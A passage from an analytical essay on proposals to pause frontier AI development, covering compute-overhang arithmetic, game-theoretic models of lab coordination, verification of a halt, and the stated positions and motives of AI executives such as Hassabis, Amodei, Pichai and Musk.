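Hassabis then asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium. AI development would slow down, but engineers would keep improving chips and data centres. When the moratorium ended, a programming prodigy in his parents' garage would have "a home computer with the power of a data center". In 2023 the few leading developers all knew each other, which gave Hassabis some hope of cooperation. After the moratorium, he said, "you'd be beholden to random actors".

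Researchers call this a compute overhang. Chips and data centres pile up while training is halted, allowing a sudden jump when it resumes. OpenAI had used the same idea in its February 2023 post, in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. The company thought reaching AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer, because there would be less of an overhang. One reader asked why, in that case, Altman was later raising money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the world's supply of compute. The question is a reason to doubt how much weight Altman gave the argument, though it does not refute it.

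The size of an overhang depends on how fast compute grows and how long the halt lasts. If usable compute grows by a factor of g each year, it will be g^t times as large after a halt of t years. With fourfold annual growth, compute would double during a six-month halt (4^0.5 = 2) and grow about a thousandfold during a five-year halt (4^5 = 1,024).

Current estimates of g vary because they measure different things. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's total stock of AI compute grew more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025. The table shows the jump in compute that would be possible after a halt if each rate continued during it.

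| What grows | Growth per year | Six-month halt | Five-year halt | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure used above | 4× | 2.0× | 1,024× | 1 million× |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | 2.2× | 3,125× | 9.8 million× |
| World stock of AI compute | 3× | 1.7× | 243× | 59,000× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 1.6× | 98× | 9,500× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 1.2× | 7× | 54× |

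The world stock of chips is the best measure for testing Hassabis's argument, because it counts the chips that would be available when a pause ended. That stock would less than double in six months. The fivefold annual rate overstates how much computing power would accumulate, because part of that growth comes from companies training for longer and spending more on each run. Epoch AI found that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. After five years at that pace, a single run would cost about 500 times as much as today, which makes the 3,125-fold jump hard to believe.

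Even on these figures, the jump after a pause would at best return labs to the path they were already on. They would lose the chance to build and study the models in between. That loss is small for a six-month pause, because frontier training compute normally doubles about once in that time, but over five years it would double more than eleven times. Hassabis's thought experiment is therefore a serious argument against a long halt, but the letter asked for a pause of at least six months, one-twentieth as long as the halt he described.

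Research also speeds up by less than compute grows. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of capability research. On that assumption, the thousandfold jump would speed up research about 32-fold, and the twofold jump by about 40%.

### What changes if a halt slows chip buying

The calculation so far assumes that companies keep buying chips they cannot use for their largest training runs. The world's stock of computing power would grow far more slowly if buyers held their yearly spending at its 2025 level. The stock tripled that year, so chips added during 2025 made up two-thirds of it by the end of the year. If each dollar then bought 49% more computing power every year, the stock after five years would be about 14 times its starting size, compared with 243 times if it had kept tripling. If all buying stopped, no chips would pile up, but each dollar saved would buy about seven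 times as much computing power after five years. Buyers would also have to wait for data centres to house the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

A pause like the one in the letter would probably not have slowed chip buying much, because it would have left existing products alone, and companies need chips to serve customers as well as to train models. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so most of the demand came from elsewhere.

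That last estimate also weakens the case against pausing, because it means sudden jumps are possible without a pause. OpenAI alone used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, which left it plenty of room to expand quickly by taking a larger share.

Compute that accumulates during a pause could even be useful. Gan's paper on risk ceilings describes a lab that normally gives half its compute to capability research. If compute grows fourfold a year and the lab starts a year late, it can follow its original research schedule with one-eighth of its compute and give the rest to safety research or customers. After a six-month delay, it would need a quarter. This works only if someone stops the lab from using all its new chips to catch up, and the pause letter contains no rule for the restart. In a longer halt, the same growth would help anyone who cheated, because a secret training programme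 could catch up with the paused labs sooner.

### The programmer in the garage

Cheaper chips alone would not give Hassabis's prodigy a data centre at home. At the current rate of improvement, someone who can afford one Nvidia H100, a chip many labs use, could buy the equivalent of about 54 in ten years. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 at the end of 2023.

Better algorithms could close the gap. If they tripled each chip's productivity every year, then after ten years a chip would be about 59,000 times as productive, and 54 chips could do what would take about three million H100s today. But Hassabis assumed that the moratorium would slow AI itself, and algorithms are unlikely to improve that much if the leading labs have stopped the experiments that produce the improvements. The danger he described is greatest under a badly designed halt that freezes large training runs for a decade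 while research on algorithms continues at full speed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI, also refused to sign the pause letter because he thought six months would achieve too little. Mallaby recounts that Yudkowsky, unlike Hassabis, called on governments to ban frontier development and shut down the computers it runs on. Mallaby treats this position as indirect support for Hassabis, but it supports only Hassabis's view that a short pause would not help, because Yudkowsky's ban would cover the hardware that Hassabis expected to keep improving.

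Hassabis's point about unknown actors has become stronger since 2023. An estimate published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 16 October 2026 put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up. That claim is weaker when the gap is so small, although followers learn partly by copying the leaders and would probably slow down as they ran out of work to copy. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped.

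## The objection that no company can stop unless the others do

An executive who believed a pause would make AI safer could still refuse to stop alone, because rivals would keep training and take the lead. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave this reason two days after the pause letter became public. Amodei made a broader version of this argument in 2025, citing foreign adversaries and the money invested in AI. By mid-2026, Hassabis had said he would favour a pause that all the big companies joined. Anthropic, by then, expected to take part in one if it could check that the others had stopped.

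### How Pichai, Amodei and Hassabis made the argument

Pichai discussed the letter on the podcast Hard Fork on 31 March 2023. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that it was not clear to him how anyone would carry out such a pause. When one of the hosts suggested that he could email his engineers, Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", and he compared AI to climate change, where nobody can get safety alone. He liked the spirit of the letter, which he took as a conversation starter.

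Pichai argued that a halt at Google would achieve little while others carried on, but he did not deny that he could send the email. OpenAI's two-week pause in July 2026 showed that a lab can stop some of its training alone, at least briefly. Competition does not prevent one company from halting for longer, though it makes a long halt expensive and perhaps pointless.

Amodei used stronger words in August 2025, in the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He said that some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation and that he did not want to take careless risks with them. But he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing the technology, because "it's just not possible". He said geopolitical adversaries would build it anyway, and anyone who proposed even slight restraint would have "many trillions of dollars of capital" against them.

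Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, had been more open to a halt in March 2023. It wrote then that if safety turned out to be very hard, the right course might be to halt AI progress while everyone worked on safety research. That plan makes sense only if a halt is possible.

Amodei's point about capital also differs from the argument about rivals. If every lab stopped together, no investor could gain by moving money to a competitor, but chipmakers, data-centre owners and shareholders would still lose money. Roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An agreement among the labs would remove the fear of being overtaken, but most of the opposition from these businesses and shareholders would remain.

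In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, its rivals would build it almost as soon. If all the democracies halted, by agreement or by law, he thought authoritarian states would carry on, because the technology is too valuable and enforcement too weak for anyone to persuade them to stop.

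Hassabis also cited China, telling his biographer that the whole world would have had to pause, "including China". He had said something similar at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He argued in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. Pichai's 2023 reply, the only one of these from the week of the letter, was about other companies and did not mention China.

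### Two versions of the collective action problem

A collective action problem arises when a group would do better if all its members acted together, but each member has a reason not to act alone. Two payoff tables show why it matters which kind of problem the labs face. In each table, two labs, A and B, each choose to stop or to race. The numbers are invented and represent everything a lab's managers care about, including profit, safety and influence. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

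In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by racing whatever the other does:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A gets one point more by racing than by stopping, whether lab B stops (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both stopped. A promise to stop does not help, because each lab would still gain a point by breaking it.

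In an assurance game, each lab prefers to stop if the other stops:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A still races if it expects B to race. But if B stops, A gets 4 by stopping and only 3 by racing, so neither lab has a reason to break its promise to stop if it trusts the other to keep the same promise. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from stopping and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so stopping is better when p is above one half.

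Trust gets harder to establish as the number of labs grows. Suppose one racing lab is enough to spoil the result, and rivals keep their promises independently of one another. A lab with three rivals would then need each to be about 79% likely to keep its promise for the same 50% chance that all of them stop. With seven rivals, each would need to be about 91% likely.

Governments can change a prisoner's dilemma by punishing labs that race. Racing gains a lab one point in that table, so a lab does better by not racing once the probability of being caught times the penalty exceeds one point. A regulator that catches half of all violations would need a penalty worth more than two points. A moratorium enforced this way works even if the labs do not trust each other.

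Managers' beliefs about the danger also affect whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. The Future of Life Institute argued in 2023 that nobody "wins" by developing AI that may be uncontrollable. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and −96 if it ends in catastrophe. A 1% chance of catastrophe lowers its expected value to 3, the same as stopping together in the prisoner's dilemma. Any higher chance creates an assurance game, in which a lab does better to stop if its rival stops, but would still race if its rival raced and created the same danger, because stopping alone would not avoid it.

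### Which version the executives' words fit

Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", since everyone may be safer if all slow down but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables because it does not cover what a lab would do if its rivals really had stopped, which is where the tables differ.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he wished AI would take five to ten more years, and the moderator told him he could just slow down. According to the Forum's transcript, he answered that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, only the "competition between me and Demis" would remain, and he was very confident that he and Demis Hassabis could work that out. So he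 saw an assurance game between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a contest in which China would race regardless of what American labs did.

Hassabis's remarks in 2026 also fit an assurance game, because he favoured a pause if the others joined. Pichai's are harder to classify. His call for government involvement suits a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises fail, but on the same podcast he spoke warmly of the voluntary approach that scientists took at the Asilomar conference.

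Neither game describes a lab that sees no benefit in a joint pause. Hassabis thought a pause could have made matters worse, and Amodei wrote in 2026 that pausing had made little sense in 2023. If those were their views at the time, a promise from every rival to pause would not have changed their answer to the pause letter.

### Signing did not mean stopping alone

The pause letter asked all key actors to stop, so a chief executive could have signed it and added that their company would stop when its main rivals did. Pichai wanted governments involved, and the letter already proposed a government moratorium as a fallback. Mollman observed that Pichai agreed with the need for regulation "if not a moratorium", so the lack of government involvement does not fully explain why he would not commit to a pause.

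Signing would still have had a drawback. The letter's signatories called on labs to pause "immediately", and Google was training Gemini by May 2023 at the latest. A head of Google who had signed and continued training would have had to explain this repeatedly to journalists and staff.

Antitrust law gives Pichai's answer more support. It forbids companies to restrict competition by agreement, so competitors who agree to hold back products may break it. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett treated this as one of the main obstacles to a joint pause. A government could remove this obstacle by approving an agreement or ordering a halt. Pichai therefore had good reason to ask for either, but on the podcast he asked only for regulation in general.

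### Whether the labs wanted a pause

The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs "themselves would like a pause" but felt pressure to keep training, and that this pressure would ease if all of them publicly committed to pausing. In effect, it claimed that the labs were in an assurance game, in which each would pause if it expected the others to do the same.

The institute had weak evidence for its claim in 2023. It pointed out that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, but Altman did both and still objected to the letter. The claim seems to describe Anthropic and Google DeepMind better in 2026, when Amodei, Hassabis and Anthropic all said they wanted more time.

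Commercial pressure had grown much stronger by then. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had risen from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. At a tenfold annual rate, revenue roughly triples in six months. During a training pause, Anthropic could have kept some of that growth by selling its existing models, but a rival with a newer model could have taken many of its customers. A company would therefore lose much more revenue by halting alone than by halting along with its rivals.

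### Whether rivals could catch up in six months

The institute's claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up depends on the size of the gap. A rival that was six months behind and kept up its pace would draw level with the leader at the end of a six-month pause, but not get ahead. In January 2026 Hassabis estimated that Chinese companies were "maybe only six months behind", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview. On that estimate, the institute's claim would have been only just true for a pause in 2026.

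Hassabis added the qualifications that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, had relied partly on the outputs of Western models, and that Chinese companies had not yet shown that they could "innovate beyond the frontier". Both support the institute's case because they suggest that these companies would slow down if the leaders stopped.

In 2023 OpenAI's nearest competitors were American companies, not Chinese ones. If OpenAI alone had agreed to stop, it could have lost its lead to Google's Gemini by December. That risk was a serious objection to one lab stopping alone, but a much weaker objection to the pause the letter proposed, which would have covered both companies.

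### The argument from China

The gap with China limits how long American labs could safely stop, but it does not rule out every pause. Amodei's own proposal depends on this. He wanted democratic countries to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, which would hold back its AI for a few years. Those countries could then use the time to build AI more carefully while staying ahead. A six-month pause would take up only part of that time.

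The buffer depended on policy that Amodei did not control. The moderator at Davos said the US government's approach was to go as fast as possible while selling chips to China, on the theory that the sales would tie Chinese firms to American suppliers. Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) also reported the comparison.

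None of the three executives cited a case in which a Chinese lab or the Chinese government had turned down an offer of a joint pause. They inferred from the value of the technology and the difficulty of enforcement that China would continue. The inference is reasonable, but a Chinese executive could say the same about the United States. If each side assumes that the other will race, both will race, even if both would prefer a joint halt. Zhang Peng's signature on the prohibition statement is slight evidence that not every Chinese developer rejects limits, but one company head's signature does not show what Beijing would do.

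Enforcement is the stronger part of the argument. A US law that binds Google and OpenAI would not bind a lab in China, so a halt in both countries would need an agreement between their governments and some way to check that both sides comply.

### How inspectors could verify a halt

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark examined this problem in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. They wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that the inputs have many other uses, and that a lab that continued in secret could take the lead. They also thought a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. The pause letter specified none of these precisely.

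A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is not visible from outside. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or carry out research. To find out what the chips were computing, inspectors would have to see the company's records or monitor the hardware. A limit on training compute gives inspectors a quantity to look for, but it does not help much unless they can tell training from other long jobs.

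Alaga and Schuett describe ways to get that information. Employees could report violations to a regulator or an ethics board. An outside auditor could have the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Companies could sign contracts that make them liable if they break their promises, and a law could impose fines. Unlike the pause letter, their scheme starts only when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer then stops work on that model and similar ones, the other developers do the same, and all of them resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

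They propose four versions of the scheme, which suit different levels of trust:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Where it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | An assurance game in which labs already trust each other |
| Agreement | A joint promise to pause under set conditions | An assurance game in which a promise creates enough trust |
| Shared auditor | A single auditor that tests the models of several developers | An assurance game in which labs want proof |
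| Law | A legal duty to test and pause, with penalties | A prisoner's dilemma as well, if the penalties are large enough |

The last column applies the two payoff tables to Alaga and Schuett's scheme. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

Among American companies in 2023, these methods would probably have been good enough for a six-month pause. Few firms could train a model beyond GPT-4, and many employees would have known about such a run, so a company that broke its word would have risked a leak and a public scandal. The main obstacle was that the companies would have had to let the auditors in.

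Verification does not have to be perfect either. A lab can resume training once it discovers a rival's secret run, so if inspectors take two months to find the run, the rival gains only about two months. Such a gain mattered less in 2023 than in 2026, when AI had begun to speed up AI research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company warned that this overstates the rise in productivity.

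International verification is much harder, because inspectors would need access to sites in rival countries. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as evidence that such checks are possible. They add that such systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the company's proposal an extremely complex form of arms control. In issue 421 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark had covered a paper on the technical tools needed to slow or stop AI progress. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that fears human extinction from AI.

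### What executives said they would do if others stopped

Hassabis gave the clearest personal answer at Davos on 20 January 2026, in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. Chang asked him to imagine that all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause the development of bigger models, "to give regulation time to catch up, to give society time to adjust", and then asked, "Would you advocate for that?" Hassabis replied, "I think so." The journalist Robert Wright described the exchange in a newsletter, which New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces.

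He then said he had always dreamed that, as artificial general intelligence came close, scientists would take the final steps together in an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause, and he cautiously agreed, saying "I think so." His caveat widened the condition from all the big companies to the whole world, but required the world to accept only minimum standards rather than a pause. He supported a pause if everyone else joined, but he was not asked whether he would stop his own training runs and did not promise to.

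Campaigners treated his answer as a first step. Stop The AI Race (2026), a protest group, said it had asked Hassabis in September 2025 to commit publicly to stopping if every other lab did. In March 2026 it organised a march to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask the same of Amodei, Altman and Musk. It wanted each of them to commit to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did so, with independent auditors checking compliance. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) explained that he joined a second march in July because the demand was so precise.

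The group also said that Amodei had told a Davos audience he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. Amodei was less definite on stage with Hassabis, where he said he was confident the two could work out the competition between them once chip sales to China ended, but did not say this would lead to a pause.

Anthropic came closest to a conditional commitment. In June 2026 it wrote that, once systems existed to check whether other labs had stopped, it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its frontier rivals verifiably did the same. It promised to help build those systems. It thought one lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which lab was ahead.

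In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry-funded US standards body that would test new frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers grew (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed at a high level. The body's rules would also cover foreign models, and models would eventually have to pass its tests to enter the US market. That would give Chinese developers a reason to submit models they wanted to sell there, but it would not stop them training models for use elsewhere.

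Altman did not go as far. On 29 July 2026 he told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace" AI as models became more capable, and that he thought this was in everyone's interest. He did not say what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed down.

| Speaker and date | Condition | What they said they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All the other big AI companies are willing to pause | Probably advocate a pause |
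| Amodei, January 2026 | The United States stops selling chips to China | Work out the remaining competition with Hassabis |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other frontier developers verifiably slow down or pause | Expects to slow down or pause temporarily |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | A standards body finds serious dangers | Supports a coordinated slowdown |
| Altman, July 2026 | None given | Supports pacing in general |

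### Interview remarks compared with a signature

Wright thought Hassabis's answer was easy to give, because nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. A conditional promise is easier to make when more rivals have to stop first, because the speaker is less likely to have to act on it. A promise that depends on every lab in the world is therefore easier to make than Anthropic's, which depends only on labs at or near the frontier.

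Signing the pause letter would not have been a promise either, but it would have put an executive's name to a demand that their own company pause from a set date for a minimum period. Journalists could have asked a signatory the next morning whether training had stopped. Hassabis's remark gave no date or length, and he could reasonably answer the same question by saying that Chang's condition had not been met.

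Anthropic's statement is more precise than an interview remark because the company published it in writing and named its condition. It is still a forecast of what the company would do, and it gives no date or list of the developers that would have to join. Days earlier, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). New shareholders would have reason to object to a halt that let rivals catch up, but much less reason if the halt began only when the rivals had stopped too.

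Unlike separate remarks, a shared text could commit Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Pichai to stop at the same time. Each would promise to stop once the other three had made the same promise, so nobody would have to go first. exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* quoted the protest's organiser, Michaël Trazzi, as saying that once everyone agreed to a conditional pause, "we can enforce this". Agreement alone would not provide inspectors or penalties. It would also work only if all four meant the same thing by stopping, but in 2026 Hassabis was answering a question about bigger models, Anthropic was writing about frontier development, and Altman was talking about pace.

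## Chief executives who signed while building AI themselves

A few executives signed a call to stop while their companies were building AI. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the month he founded X.AI, a future competitor of OpenAI. Emad Mostaque signed it as head of Stability AI, and Zhang Peng signed the prohibition statement as head of Z.ai. Kahn also named Connor Leahy, who ran an AI lab called Conjecture, among the pause letter's signatories. None of them stopped work as a result of signing, so their cases are a good test of how much can be inferred from a signature.

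### Three possible motives

An executive might sign and keep building because they want a rule that binds every company, including their own, and see little point in stopping before that rule exists. They might want to slow down rivals who are ahead of them. Or they might expect no halt, and sign because they lose nothing by it and it puts their opinion on record.

Any of these motives can lead an executive to sign. Suppose a halt is worth V to the executive, the chance that their signature brings it about is p, and they gain R in reputation by signing. Signing is then worth p × V + R. If p is close to zero, V hardly matters. To use invented numbers, an executive who would lose 100 points from a halt still gains by signing if p is one in a thousand and R is one point, because the expected loss is only a tenth of a point. A signature on a hopeless appeal is therefore poor evidence that the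 signatory wants it to succeed.

Continuing to build does not show which motive an executive had either, since an executive with any of them would keep building while rivals kept training. Conduct that requires the signatory to give something up is more useful evidence.

| Motive | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that binds everyone | Backing limits that would restrict the signatory's own company | Opposing such limits, or hiding work they would cover |
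| Slowing those ahead | Backing limits only while they fall mainly on rivals | Backing limits that would cost the signatory a lead |
| A signature that costs nothing | Signing similar texts and doing nothing further | Spending money or political influence to bring about a halt |

### How Musk's company began

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk's X.AI comes into existence in Nevada |
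| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 29 March | The pause letter becomes public with Musk's signature |
| 12 April | News outlets cover Musk's purchase of 10,000 chips for Twitter |
| 14 April | The Nevada filing comes to light |
| 12 July | Musk launches the company publicly as xAI |
| 29 September | A six-month pause would have ended |
| 4 November | xAI's chosen date for releasing its first model to a select group |

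The founding date comes from a state business filing that lists Musk as a director, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023). X.AI was founded five days before GPT-4 came out and almost three weeks before the letter did. Lopatto and Robertson (2026) wrote that Musk signed the letter shortly before he incorporated the company, but the filing shows that he incorporated it first.

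In July 2023, Musk said he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way" after seeing that development was unlikely to slow down soon, as Fortune (2023) reported. He had warned about AI for years and may well have reached that view before March. But the failure of the pause letter cannot have been his reason for founding X.AI, because he founded the company before the letter was published.

Hiring researchers and buying chips are better evidence of a plan to train models than registering a company, which is cheap and which Musk could have left dormant. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly bought thousands of GPUs for a Twitter AI project* described the purchase of 10,000 graphics processing units, the type of chip that labs use for training, more than a month after Twitter hired two former DeepMind researchers. Silicon Republic's *Musk could take on OpenAI with generative AI investment* (2023) covered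 the purchase on 12 April, so the researchers had probably joined by early March. The purchase was described as "recent", so it could have come before or after the letter. The chips were for Twitter, not X.AI, but Musk controlled both companies, and xAI's first model drew on live posts from Twitter, by then renamed X.

Musk removed any doubt about xAI's purpose at its July launch. Two days later, he said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

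### What a pause would have required of xAI

xAI trained a prototype called Grok-0 after the launch. It had 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and came close to a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion. The company then built Grok-1, its first public model, over about four months. Some of this work fell before 29 September, within the proposed six months.

The pause would still have allowed Grok-1, which was below the letter's limit. Fortune (2023) reported that in xAI's tests, Grok-1 beat an older ChatGPT model but fell short of GPT-4, a gap xAI attributed to GPT-4's much larger training data and compute. *Grok This*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the release, made the same point and added that seven months had passed since the letter. Musk had also not promised to refrain from releasing such a model.

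That limit also gave him a commercial reason to sign. OpenAI (2025) argued in counterclaims against Musk that the effect of a moratorium would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". This is a legal opponent's account of his motives, but it is partly right about the effect, because any company whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could have kept improving them while OpenAI waited.

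The pause would have given Musk only a small advantage, because OpenAI was apparently not training a successor to GPT-4 and xAI was still behind GPT-4 in November. But in March he may have expected a larger one if he believed the claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, which Altman later disputed.

### How Musk explained his signature

On the day he launched xAI, Musk said he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, NBC San Diego reported. A month earlier, at a technology conference in France, he had said he signed the letter to state "for the record" that there should be a pause, according to Mollman. In November, after a user on X pointed out that he had supported the letter and then released Grok, Musk replied that he had known the letter was "futile" and wanted to be on record as recommending a pause, Benzinga reported.

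These remarks are good evidence that Musk thought the chance of a halt was close to zero, but not that he didn't want one. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the letter, had not expected an immediate pause either. He told Albergotti (2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*) that his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. If expecting the letter to fail were a sign of bad faith, the same charge would apply to Tegmark.

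Tegmark also defended Musk's decision to build. In an interview that AIPressRoom reposted from MIT Technology Review in September 2023, he said that Musk "obviously" wanted a pause but felt he had to "stay in the game" as long as there wasn't one. Other executives gave the same argument for not stopping alone, but unlike them, Musk had signed the letter. Tegmark knew Musk well but was not neutral, because Musk advised his institute.

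Musk's silence about X.AI when he signed is harder to explain. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him about it on 30 April 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of other people had signed, Lopatto and Robertson reported. That was true, and it explains why he felt free to keep building, but not why he listed SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter beside his name and left out X.AI. Readers of the letter would have wanted to know about X.AI because it was the company with the most direct interest in a pause.

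OpenAI alleges in its counterclaims that, a few weeks after the letter, Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential OpenAI documents on the grounds that Musk was a former donor and director, again without mentioning X.AI. If the allegation is accurate, Musk's silence about X.AI was more than an oversight when he signed the letter.

The trial did not settle why Musk signed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity in front of the jury, according to Fortune (2026), and Savitt's questions about the letter were only a small part of the case. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury then found Musk had sued too late.

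### What Musk did after 2023

Musk expanded xAI far beyond what a company needs to keep a foothold in the industry. By April 2025 it had built Colossus, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia chips, ten times as many as he reportedly bought for Twitter in 2023. Construction took three months, and he reportedly planned to expand it to more than a million chips. OpenAI cites these figures in its counterclaims to portray Musk as a rival, but they come largely from press coverage.

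"Staying in the game" could justify some of this, because a company far behind the frontier has little influence over how others develop AI. But Musk testified in 2026 that xAI was the smallest of the main AI developers and probably would not be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. If so, xAI had limited power to make the outcome safer while adding another competitor to the race that made a pause difficult. Musk accepted at the trial that the conflict between profit and safety also applied to xAI.

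In November 2024 Musk also asked a court for an emergency order that would have stopped OpenAI's corporate restructuring and, by OpenAI's account, much of its business. The court refused in March 2025. In February 2025 a group of investors that included xAI offered $97.375 billion for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit parent, and the board rejected the offer. Both moves would have affected one competitor without restricting xAI, which is consistent with wanting to slow companies that were ahead. But Musk's stated complaint was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and he could have believed that regardless of his views on a pause.

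There is less evidence that Musk has backed limits that would bind xAI. In June 2023 he called for strong regulation of advanced AI. At the trial, when Savitt asked whether he had ever posted about AI regulation, he said he didn't know off the top of his head. He and xAI were also fighting a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, though someone could oppose that law and still favour a limit on dangerous training runs.

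Musk did not sign the prohibition statement, which supported a rule that would cover both xAI and its rivals, although he endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026. He had also not signed the extinction statement, which contained no demands. An executive who signs any statement that requires nothing of him would probably have signed both, so the missing signatures are evidence against the idea that Musk's 2023 signature was an empty gesture. They are also some evidence against the idea that he wanted a universal rule, but he may have objected to the wording, and nobody has to sign every petition they partly agree with.

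The most plausible explanation combines the motives. Musk probably did want a general pause, thought it would not happen, and saw that his new company would lose nothing if it did. His messages from March 2023 about X.AI's plans could show how much his company's position mattered to him, as could his reaction to a lower limit. A letter that asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-3.5 would have delayed Grok-1 as well as OpenAI's next model, so supporting it would have gone against his company's interests.

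### Mostaque's signatures

Stability AI helped create Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. It was unclear how a limit based on GPT-4, which produced text, would apply to image generators. Unless Stability AI was preparing an unusually large general-purpose model, Mostaque could have complied with the pause without interrupting the work that had made his company famous.

He therefore risked about as little as Musk did by signing, and the pause would likewise have restricted larger competitors. But he had left Stability AI by the time he signed the prohibition statement, so a wish to protect the company cannot explain that signature. His three signatures over two and a half years suggest a lasting concern about advanced AI, though someone who thought such statements were harmless might also have signed all three.

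Stability AI's training plans from the spring of 2023 would help show whether Mostaque gave anything up by signing the pause letter. He would have done so if the company had intended to build a competitor to GPT-4 and he put it off. Support from him for limits on image generators would also suggest that he was willing to restrict his own company, since such limits would have affected Stability AI first.

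### Zhang's signature

Zhang's company develops the GLM family of language models. It released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-4.6 at the end of September. At the September launch, Zhang told reporters that superintelligence was too vague a concept to assign a date to, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. He said AI might surpass people in one or several respects by 2030 but would "likely still" fall far short in many others. About three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute launched the prohibition statement, which Zhang signed.

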